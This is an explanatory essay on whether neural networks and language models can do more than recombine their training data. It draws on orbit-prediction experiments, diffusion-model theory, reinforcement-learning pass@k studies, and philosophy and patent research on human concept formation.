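### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = G·m₁m₂/r², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them. His law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also discover Newton's law.

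They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence of planet positions. On solar systems that were not in its training data, it scored above 0.9999 on R², a measure where 1 means a perfect match. Its mean squared error was about 2,000 times larger 100 steps ahead than one step ahead, but the error at 100 steps was still about 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

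They used an idea from the "no free lunch" theorem to find out what the network had learned. No learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible rules, so a method can only do well by favouring some rules over others. Least-squares line fitting, for example, favours straight lines. If a network has learned Newton's mechanics, it should favour rules based on masses, distances and speeds, and should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces.

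The network failed this test. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on orbits from our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. Five separate samples gave five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When a simple method made the predictions from the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the wrong laws came from the network's predictions rather than the search.

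They also ran a small test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most predictions were poor. All three models could have written down Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

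In the MIT article *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team had asked whether AI had made the leap to world models so far, not whether it could. His co-author Sendhil Mullainathan still thinks AI models can't infer a general world model from sparse data, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article from September. That article also describes a "July 2026" experiment with the same result, but the details match the 2025 paper, so the experiment is probably not new.

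Liu and colleagues found that one cause of the network's failure was the way it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training on 20 billion data points, its internal map of space was rough, and without accurate distances it could not calculate the force. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training, as before. The network now had accurate positions but still learned Kepler's ellipses. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the forces less accurately (about 0.9).

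Giving the network less information finally brought it closer to Newton's law. Under that law, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one, provided that they are close together in time. When Liu and colleagues hid all the earlier positions, the results reversed, and they could read the forces from the network with an R² of 0.999 but the ellipse with only about 0.9. Being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues preferred to test behaviour. Even so, the change is hard to explain unless the network was now computing something much closer to forces.

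The Newtonian network predicted orbits less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses. An ellipse fitted to 100 past positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so training for accurate prediction favoured the ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better on orbits unlike any in training.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, cites the orbit experiment as evidence that learned systems tend to settle for "heuristic shortcuts rather than causal laws" unless something steers them towards the right kind of rule. Later results fit both parts of this claim. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a system that searches for formulas instead of adjusting a large general-purpose network. From the orbits of 308 asteroids, it recovered an acceleration law with Newton's inverse-square term and underestimated the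 strength of the sun's gravity by only 0.06%. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on unlabelled simulated orbits captured another of Kepler's laws, which relates the size of an orbit to how often the planet goes round. The network's exponent was −1.4991, compared with the correct value of −1.5, though researchers already knew which law to look for. Learned systems can evidently find laws in orbits, but accurate prediction alone does not lead every system to do so.

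### Is anything really inside the training data?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) disputes the claim, often used to sum up such failures, that neural networks "only interpolate", meaning that they fill in gaps between their training examples. On the usual geometric definition, a new case is an interpolation if it lies within the smallest convex shape that contains all the training examples. In one dimension, this means between the smallest and largest values. But an image has thousands of dimensions, one or more for each pixel, and with that many, almost every new case lies outside the shape.

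In a simplified case with 100 training examples, a new value of one feature has a 99/101 chance of falling between the lowest and highest values so far. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that all of them do is (99/101)^1000, about two in a billion. Even then, the new case could lie outside the smallest convex shape containing the training examples. Pixels in real images are not independent, and developers have far more than 100 examples, but Balestriero and colleagues found that test images from standard collections also fell outside this shape. Networks classify many of these images correctly, so in this sense they routinely extrapolate.

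This makes "only interpolates" a poor description, but it doesn't restore the guarantees, which depend on whether new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, not on whether they lie inside the shape those examples form. An ordinary test photograph can lie outside that shape and still come from the same distribution. KataGo's opponent, however, left the distribution by deliberately producing positions that almost never arise in normal play.

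A more practical objection is that developers can keep widening the training distribution until it leaves out little of importance. Training on examples up to x = 10 would have ruled out the line that failed there. Language models have taken this approach further than any earlier system, and they do well on some problems whose answers they cannot have memorised. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague, who collected research results that other physicists had never published. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of them on their own, and by the time the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. The problems were new, although many of the methods needed to solve them presumably were not. Wide training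 clearly lets models handle much more than the particular cases in their training data.

Language models can also adapt after training, by learning from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights and by reasoning at length before they answer. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (2026) tested this with invented theories that no model could have read about. A model saw problems that followed a hidden theory and had to write the theory down. The researchers then measured how much its version helped in solving further problems. In the first of three families of problems, the stronger model's theories gave 60% of the benefit of the true one, and two of its three attempts rediscovered the hidden condition. It came close in another family and failed in the remaining one. A weaker model's theories gave 39% of the benefit in the first family and almost none in the others.

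Extra effort helped there too. In one case, the researchers had the model write several theories and kept the one that worked best on problems they had held back. This replaced a useless theory with one that gave 28% of the possible benefit. The line-fitting program produced only one line and could not compare it with other curves.

A system that tests its ideas can still make an assumption it doesn't test. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), AI agents had to work out the laws of invented universes. One agent correctly concluded that gravity in its universe weakened in proportion to distance rather than distance squared, and checked the strength of the force in two ways. It then stated that all 26 bodies attracted one another, as they would under Newton's law. In fact, only the central body exerted any pull, and the agent's explanation scored four out of ten.

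## Do learned systems only recombine what they were trained on?

The agent that assumed mutual attraction in its invented universe was reusing a familiar law where it didn't apply. Critics say that learned systems only ever reuse what they were trained on, and that they succeed when it happens to fit. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, gives the most careful recent version of this criticism in his speech *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026).

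### Sutton's argument

Sutton criticizes generators that learn only from examples and don't check their own output. He compares their work to the paper in an old joke, whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that when the output is good, its quality usually comes from the texts or images the system learned from. When the output goes beyond them, it does so at random, and people call the result a hallucination if the user wanted a fact. He doesn't conclude that generators are useless, since nobody wants new facts in a summary.

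Sutton describes discovery as three steps. Variation produces different options, evaluation identifies the good ones, and selective retention keeps them for further use. He sees the same steps in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. A generator can do the first step, but without evaluation the novelty, in Sutton's words, "flickers away and is lost". A generator asked for 100 bridge designs will produce 100 different ones, but if it can't determine which would stand up, the best design has no more effect on what it does next than the worst.

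By this standard, he counts several AI systems as capable of "true creativity and true discovery". AlphaGo is one, because its moves can be judged by whether they improve the chance of winning. Others are AlphaProof, a DeepMind system whose mathematical proofs a computer can check, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run its code and see whether it works. A person can also evaluate the output, for instance by picking the best of several generated pictures. Sutton's claim is therefore much narrower than the slogan that AI only recombines. It assumes that a generator's output cannot be both good and new except by luck, and that nothing evaluates that output.

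### Can a generator be good and new at once?

The first premise is too strong. Suppose a program fits a straight line to three examples, in which 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. Given 10, it outputs 20. Nobody would call that answer creative, but it was not in the examples and involved no randomness, and it is correct if the true rule is doubling. The program produced it by extending a pattern in the data beyond the examples. Such extensions often fail, as the line fitted to a curve did, but not always.

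François Fleuret, a machine learning researcher, made a more ambitious version of this point in a reply to Sutton. He argued that a model of innovative people's output can itself produce new ideas. A language model's training text includes many passages in which someone notices an anomaly, drops an assumption and tries another. Learning how the person works through the problem, as well as what they concluded, helps the model predict how such passages continue. A model that had learned this could apply it to an anomaly nobody has written about and could produce a new idea, even though it was trained only to predict text.

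The orbit experiments show why this might not happen. A network learned to predict planets' orbits very accurately without finding the law that governs them, so a model could learn to predict scientists' prose without learning how scientists think. Published work also leaves out most of the ideas its authors tried and rejected, so a model has fewer examples of bad ideas being rejected. Fleuret's reply shows that learning from examples doesn't rule out new ideas, but it doesn't show how often a model will produce them or whether it can recognise them.

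### Is evaluation really missing?

Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, is among the critics who reject Sutton's distinction between generators and systems capable of discovery. The distinction is hard to apply. Claude Code consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model open files and run programs. If a user asks the same model for code but doesn't let it run anything, it counts only as a generator under Sutton's distinction, even though its weights are identical.

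Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even less clear, because a model benefits from the evaluations it received in training even when no checker is running. Models also evaluate their work as they go, though their judgement, like a scientist's, can be wrong. In a long chain of reasoning, a model may try a method, run into a contradiction and start again.

Few people in 2026 use a model that has learned only from examples, so the strict form of Sutton's argument applies to little of today's AI. The argument is stronger where no reliable check exists. When a model proposes a plan for a hardware shop or an explanation of why a friendship ended, it can check its answer only against its own judgement, which it acquired from human writing and from training on other tasks. According to The Decoder, how far evaluation loops can extend beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks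 is an open question.

### How an image generator makes a new picture

Researchers can say exactly where the novelty comes from in convolutional diffusion models, one kind of image generator. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived formulas that predict the individual pictures a trained network will produce.

A diffusion model makes pictures out of random noise. Developers train it by mixing increasing amounts of noise into each training picture until nothing of the picture remains. At any stage, the noisy version is √a times the original plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a falls from 1 to 0. The network learns how to change each pixel to undo this process. To make a picture, the model starts with pure noise and applies these changes step by step.

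A network that learned this task perfectly would never produce anything new. The best possible estimate of the direction in which to change a noisy picture x is

Σ W(i) · (√a · x(i) − x) / (1 − a)

where x(i) is the i-th training picture and W(i) is the probability that x started out as that picture. Every training picture pulls x towards itself, and the most probable ones pull hardest. As x moves closer to one of them, that picture becomes more probable still and pulls harder.

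In the simplest case, each picture is a single pixel and the training set contains one black picture (−1) and one white one (+1). When half the noise variance is left, a pixel with the value 0.3 has a 70% chance of having started out white, so the process moves it towards white. By the time the noise variance has dropped to 0.1, the pixel has reached about 0.69 and the probability is above 99.999%. It finishes at exactly +1, a copy of a training picture, and the same thing happens when the training set is a million large photographs.

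Anything original in the output must therefore come from the network's failure to learn its task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli traced this failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. Such a network calculates how to change each pixel from only the pixels around it. It also makes the same calculation everywhere, so except near the edges it has no information about where in the picture a pixel is. At best, it can estimate which small patch of which training picture the surrounding pixels came from. Distant parts of the new picture can end up matching patches from different training pictures, producing a mosaic of those patches.

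Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a network that looks at squares of 3 × 3 pixels and is trained on two larger pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two pictures. The local network can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the pixels in the square centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in each square match the one in the middle. Such stripes can be arranged in nearly 4.9 million ways in a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, and other patterns also qualify.

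To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formulas and some trained networks the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The networks were trained on small images of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. Across these collections, the median r² between the formulas' pictures and the networks' pictures ranged from about 0.9 to 0.96. The formulas needed no training, but the researchers had to measure how large an area of the image the networks used at each stage. This area started large and shrank to less than about five pixels across.

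That shrinking explains the networks' well-known fault of sometimes drawing trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, mistakes the formulas also predicted. Near the end of the process, two places more than a few pixels apart can each become a leg, because the network fills in each one without any information about how many legs there already are.

The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such network the median r² was 0.77, well above the perfect memoriser's 0.48. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, and no one had a full theory of how attention does this. Most of the powerful image generators use attention, and language models work differently, so the patch theory can't simply be extended to either.

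The simplest networks literally do only recombine their training data, since each pixel they produce is the centre of some training patch. Sutton's first premise still fails for these networks, because their pictures are new as wholes, and they hold together because each patch has to fit its neighbours. His second premise holds up better, because nothing in the process checks the number of legs.

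### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If evaluation is the missing ingredient, adding it should let a system discover things. Developers add it to language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the model's answers. This training greatly improves models' mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what the base model (the model before this training) could already do. The second possibility is called "sharpening".

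Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for sharpening using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of the n attempts, drawn at random, include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

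Imagine a test with two problems, and suppose training makes a model much better at the first but leads it to give up the approach that occasionally solved the second:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is far ahead. With seven or more attempts, the base model is ahead because it sometimes solves B, which the trained model never does.

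Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on 821 olympiad-level mathematics problems held out of training. Its pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They saw similar crossovers in programming and in problems with pictures. They also read the reasoning behind one base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses didn't explain the base models' success. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

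Their explanation is that the number of possible texts is so vast that a model can only explore near what it already tends to write. Anything far from that is probably nonsense and earns no reward. They presented this as a limit of current methods that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might remedy. The loss also isn't inevitable. In their own comparison of six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three left pass@256 level with the base model's or slightly above it.

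Several later studies support sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) described sharpening as the explanation the field had largely settled on, although pass@256 did not shrink in its own small experiment. Some of the evidence is very thin. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, partly because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

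Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked how many of the published crossovers could be due to chance. He compared nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with their base models. Only one crossover passed his statistical test, narrowly, and it failed once he corrected for testing multiple models. The length limit on answers also affected the results, because base models tend to ramble and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version. That pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

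Yang then ran a cleaner test, with the longer limit and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one model's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. The crossover is therefore real for some models but not universal.

Yang's most useful finding is that the whole loss came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. On most of these, it failed even when Yang gave it as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. Training did not simply favour easy problems over hard ones, because hard problems became easier on average and problems that the base model found equally hard could fare very differently. The base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but after training, the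 model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The failures look more like mistakes that training reinforced than a limit on what models can learn.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the idea in another way. They trained three small models to favour the answers that were already most probable under the model, with no signal about which were correct. This should have been enough if sharpening were all that mattered, but the gains were limited and training was unstable. Rewarding correct answers worked much better, so evaluation evidently contributes something that the base model's own probabilities don't contain.

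### From never to always

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks on which the base model never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such tasks from Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in any model's training data. In a typical puzzle, the model must design a factory that accepts only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

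On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved nothing in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for the share of test cases that an attempted solution handled correctly. The model then began to produce full solutions, though very rarely. At that point they switched to rewarding only full solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

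The puzzle-solving was a new ability if we count only what the base model could do in a practical number of attempts. The base model might have succeeded in a million attempts, but by that standard AlphaZero learned nothing new either, since the random moves it began with would eventually produce any legal game. Yue and colleagues also consider only practical numbers of attempts, and acknowledge that with an astronomically large number even random text would contain the right answer. But the partial credit gave the model a good deal of help, and the same training method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles.

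Reinforcement learning may do both in turn. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights, far more than most of the models in this dispute. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. They concluded that the model first discovered ways of reasoning it had not shown before and then became more reliable at using them. But they also call these ways of reasoning "dormant" in the base model, which fits the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the model already has.

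Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with separate lessons on features such as gravity and moving walls. Its success on unseen combinations of these features rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. But the model still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever. Sun and colleagues modelled their tests on Boden's types of creativity, and these problems represent transformation. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier test of the same kind in mathematics, also found almost no success on problems that needed a new strategy, but it found much less success at combining skills than Sun and colleagues did. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because a model can join separate pieces of code.

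Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from a few two-part problems, and reinforcement learning then made them much better at problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, they made no progress, although they could do every part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

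Nearly all these experiments used small, openly available models, often trained for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on the leading models of late 2026, because the companies don't release the base models. The near-zero scores on new strategies are from 2025 and may not hold for models trained with far more computation.

### Which versions of the claim survive

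Some versions of the claim that learned systems only recombine their training data are false. A model can write correct programs in a language that didn't exist when its original training ended, so it isn't just pasting together stored passages. Learned systems can also exceed the quality of their examples when something evaluates their attempts. AlphaGo, for instance, started from human games and came to play better than the people in them.

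Other versions of the claim are true but uninformative, since every new text consists of existing words and every proof consists of existing logical steps. The claim becomes informative only if a critic specifies which pieces a system can't go beyond. Kamb and Ganguli specified them for simple image networks, and the claim held. For the small language models of 2025, the pieces were roughly the solution strategies that a model had already learned, and training on related problems seldom produced new ones.

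A strong version of the claim can't currently be tested on the leading models. When such a model produces a surprising argument, as many did in mathematics during 2026, critics can suspect that it found the key idea in some forgotten paper. Outsiders can't search the training data to check, and even a full search for the wording could miss the same idea in different notation or another field. Invented puzzles like Manufactoria's and unpublished results like those in Raju's physics test guarantee that the question is new to the model, but the idea needed to answer it may not be new.

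## Do people do more than recombine?

Critics who complain that machines only recombine imply that people do something else. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, write that human intelligence does not come from "merely mechanically recombining what came before", because people understand old ideas well enough to find a way into new ones. Critics disagree about what else people do. Deutsch says they create explanations, and Zahavy says they make leaps like the one Einstein made on his way to relativity. Yet Budd and Scarfe also describe reasoning as breaking the unknown into familiar pieces, and philosophers have long argued over whether people can do anything more.

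### Hume's four operations

David Hume thought people could not do more than recombine what they have experienced. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (Hume, 1748), he divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as the pain of great heat, and ideas, the fainter copies that people use when they remember or imagine. He held that imagination, though it seems unlimited, can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or reduce the materials that experience provides. In his view, we think of a golden mountain by joining the ideas of gold and a mountain, and we form the idea of God by increasing without limit the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds.

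Hume argued that people can only recombine material from experience. Every idea he examined broke down into simple parts copied from experience, and he challenged his opponents to produce one that didn't. He also observed that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so a blind man has no notion of colours.

Hume then gave an exception to his own rule that simple ideas come from experience. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone lays out all the others in order from dark to light. He will notice a gap, and Hume believed he could imagine the missing shade. Hume thought the case too unusual to matter. But filling a gap between known examples is interpolation, which critics readily agree machines can do, and here it produces a simple idea that did not come from experience.

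Hume's theory has more trouble explaining ideas that are harder to picture than a golden mountain. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, a summary of her book on how children acquire concepts, Carey (2011) argues that people can't build the meanings of "cause", "good" or "seven" out of sights, sounds and feelings. A chemist may define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but the concepts "element" and "atomic number" aren't sensations either.

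### Fodor's puzzle

Jerry Fodor raised a more general difficulty in 1975. Suppose learning a concept means guessing what a word applies to and testing the guess. A child who hears people call certain objects "blicks" might guess that blicks are round and striped, and further examples might support her guess. She can make that guess only because she already has the concepts "round" and "striped".

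Suppose that "blick" is a primitive concept, one that no combination of her other concepts can express. The correct guess would have to contain the concept itself, such as "a thing is a blick if it is a blick." She can test that guess only if she can frame it, and she can frame it only if she already has the concept. Learning can therefore give her new combinations of concepts but no new primitives.

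Fodor also thought that few concepts can be defined in terms of simpler ones. He concluded, at least for a time, that the concepts expressed by single words are innate. On this view, the concept of an electron was available to people long before physics existed, and scientists, like everyone else, recombine concepts they were born with. This is hard to believe, but we can't tell from that alone which step in the argument is wrong.

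Carey accepts that learning involves testing hypotheses, but she denies that the learner must start with all the necessary concepts. She argues that a learner can acquire a symbol, which she calls a placeholder, before learning what it means. At first, the learner knows only how the placeholder relates to other symbols. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* gives the example of statistics students, who can probably learn that "alpha" and the "critical value" are inversely related without understanding what either is.

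### How children learn to count

Carey's main example is counting. She argues that babies have two systems for quantity. One tracks up to three or four individual objects at a time but has no symbol for how many there are. The other estimates the size of larger groups, but too roughly to distinguish ten things from eleven. Learning a language adds a third resource, grammatical distinctions like "a dog" versus "some dogs", but none of the three can represent exactly ten.

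Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the first few number words while pointing at objects. To these children, "one, two, three, four" means no more than "a, b, c, d". Researchers test their understanding by asking for a certain number of objects. *Differential Development of Children's Understanding of the Cardinality of Small Numbers* describes children who understand only "one". When asked for two or three objects, they usually hand over more than one but don't distinguish between the two requests. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* reports an experiment in which many three-year-olds who could count to five failed to hand over five objects.

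Children work out what "two" means about seven to nine months after they learn "one", and later work out "three" and "four". Carey suggests that they attach each word to a remembered model, such as a pair of imagined objects for "two", and check whether the things in front of them match it one to one. This method works only up to about four, because the system that tracks objects can't hold any more.

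Then the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. She concludes that the same holds for the rest of the list, so "six" must mean one more than "five", although she has never had a model of six objects. The whole process takes a year and a half to two years from when she learns to recite the list. Once children have made this last step, they succeed at a range of tasks they previously failed, such as working out how many objects there will be after someone adds another.

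A follower of Fodor can object that the child needs the concept "one more" to draw this conclusion, so she can't have learned it by drawing it. Carey answers that the information was already there in the way the child matched sets, but not as a symbol. When she matches two objects against three, one is left over, whether or not she can think about this. Counting gives her a symbol for it. This is a good reply to the claim that she must have had the concept all along, but it doesn't fully explain why she picks the right generalisation. She could instead conclude that the number list eventually starts again, as the days of the week do after seven.

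Psychologists and philosophers still dispute Carey's account. Her response to critics, *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), reports that some doubted whether children's concepts ever change so radically, while others thought such change was much more common than she had allowed. Margolis and Laurence, in *Beyond the building blocks model* (2011), agree that people can learn new primitive concepts, but think people have other ways of doing so. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, found that the age at which children gained access to language was related to how well they represented small quantities. Language may therefore affect even the abilities that Carey's account takes as its starting point.

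In Carey's description, the child combines an existing ordered list, the grammar of quantity and mental models of small sets that she already has. This lets her think something she couldn't think before, because "seven" can't be defined using only the symbols a baby has.

Adults also give her the list, whereas scientists have to make up their own placeholders. Kepler proposed that the sun moves the planets by means of a *vis motrix*, or moving force, when he had little idea what that could be. He filled in the details over several years by comparing it with light and magnetism. Newton's concept of gravity descends from Kepler's, but it explains why planets depart from motion in a straight line at constant speed, rather than why they move at all.

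Some new concepts come from splitting an old one. Many children insist that a single grain of rice weighs nothing, because they have one concept of heaviness that covers both weight and density. A teacher can point out that 50 grains do register on the scales, then use drawings of dots in boxes, where the total number of dots stands for weight and the number per box for density. Pupils who make the distinction can work out a rule for why some objects float, which they had no way to state before. None of Hume's four operations obviously covers this kind of change.

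### Two centuries of patents

Case studies can show that people sometimes form new concepts, but not how much of human invention depends on doing so. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied this question using US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in an invention with one or more technology codes. There were about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. One code covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices.

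Youn and colleagues treated each code as a building block and checked whether a patent's exact set of codes had appeared before. About 60% of patents introduced a new set and 40% reused an old one, a ratio that held for almost 200 years. Overall, 77% of patents had at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but inventors are not about to run out of combinations, because 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs, without counting larger sets.

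Many patents combine closely related technologies. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had all their codes in a single class. The share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class. *Technology networks* (2018), another study of patent codes, however, found as many links between the broad sections of the classification as within them.

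Science has a similar mixture of old and new. Youn and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, which found that highly cited scientific papers pair conventional knowledge with unusual combinations. Citations measure influence, though, and a paper can be influential without introducing a new concept.

These studies are good evidence that recombination accounts for a large part of human invention. They can't show that it accounts for all invention, because they describe every invention using categories that people also had to invent. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to earlier patents that used the same technology, so an invention that once fitted no category can appear in the data as an ordinary combination. This practice may also exaggerate the decline in new codes, since a code created in 1980 can first appear in the data on a patent from 1880.

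The largest ideas may not appear in the data at all. A US patent covers a single invention made of closely related parts, so nobody could patent the aeroplane as such. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way of controlling a flying machine.

Automated measures of novelty can have the same limitation. Krenn and Champion (2026) note in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that some AI systems for generating research ideas treat an idea as novel if it links two concepts not yet linked in a network of existing knowledge. A concept that isn't yet in the network can't count as novel by that measure.

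### Who decides what counts?

Patent examiners decide when an invention needs a new code. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that communities of scientists do the equivalent work in science. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins replies that BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate data from noise and decide what to look for.

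Collins expects machines to excel in sciences he calls "hypernormal", where researchers no longer disagree about the entities and rules and lack only the time and resources to work through the remaining puzzles. His example is molecular biology, and he puts AI's success at predicting how proteins fold in the same class as its success at chess. Language models do less well at the frontier of research, because new ideas begin in conversation among small groups of experts, and the models have access only to what people later write down.

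*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates this with an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Many scientists who built one from the circuit diagram stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its arrangement, mounting the capacitor upside down just above the upper electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential. People could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked, and the explanation became widely understood only later.

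Experts also use unwritten knowledge to decide what to ignore. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who rejected their standard method of detection. One respondent praised its text, equations and figures, but none of the physicists planned to study it further. They didn't recognise the author or the journal, and the style reminded them of cranks who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might also dismiss the paper, using word statistics. They worry that such a model would dismiss every radical idea, while physicists sometimes consider one if they respect the person behind it.

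In April 2025, Collins and Thorne adapted the Monty Hall problem to test how language models handle something unfamiliar. In the standard problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after the apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing a goat. All 20 language models advised switching, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted did consider it.

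The experiment is weak, though the contrast is striking. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and excluded four, two of them for giving no explanation. The participants had also just read an explanation of the ordinary problem, so the mention of an apocalypse would have stood out. The models are also now out of date. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would get the answer right, but only because people would by then have written about it or developers would have inserted it by hand. On that reasoning, no later success with the same puzzle could count against their view.

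One of Collins and Thorne's own observations counts against their argument. ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors in 2023 but later got it right, which they attribute to online discussion of that version. But when Collins tried another variant, in which the doors were opaque and the goats left droppings on the way to their boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They call this "a puzzle". Most likely, the model had learned something more general than the answer to the glass-door version. Reinforcement learning also weakens their argument, because it can make a model more likely to produce solutions that were rare or absent in its training text, as it did with the Manufactoria puzzles.

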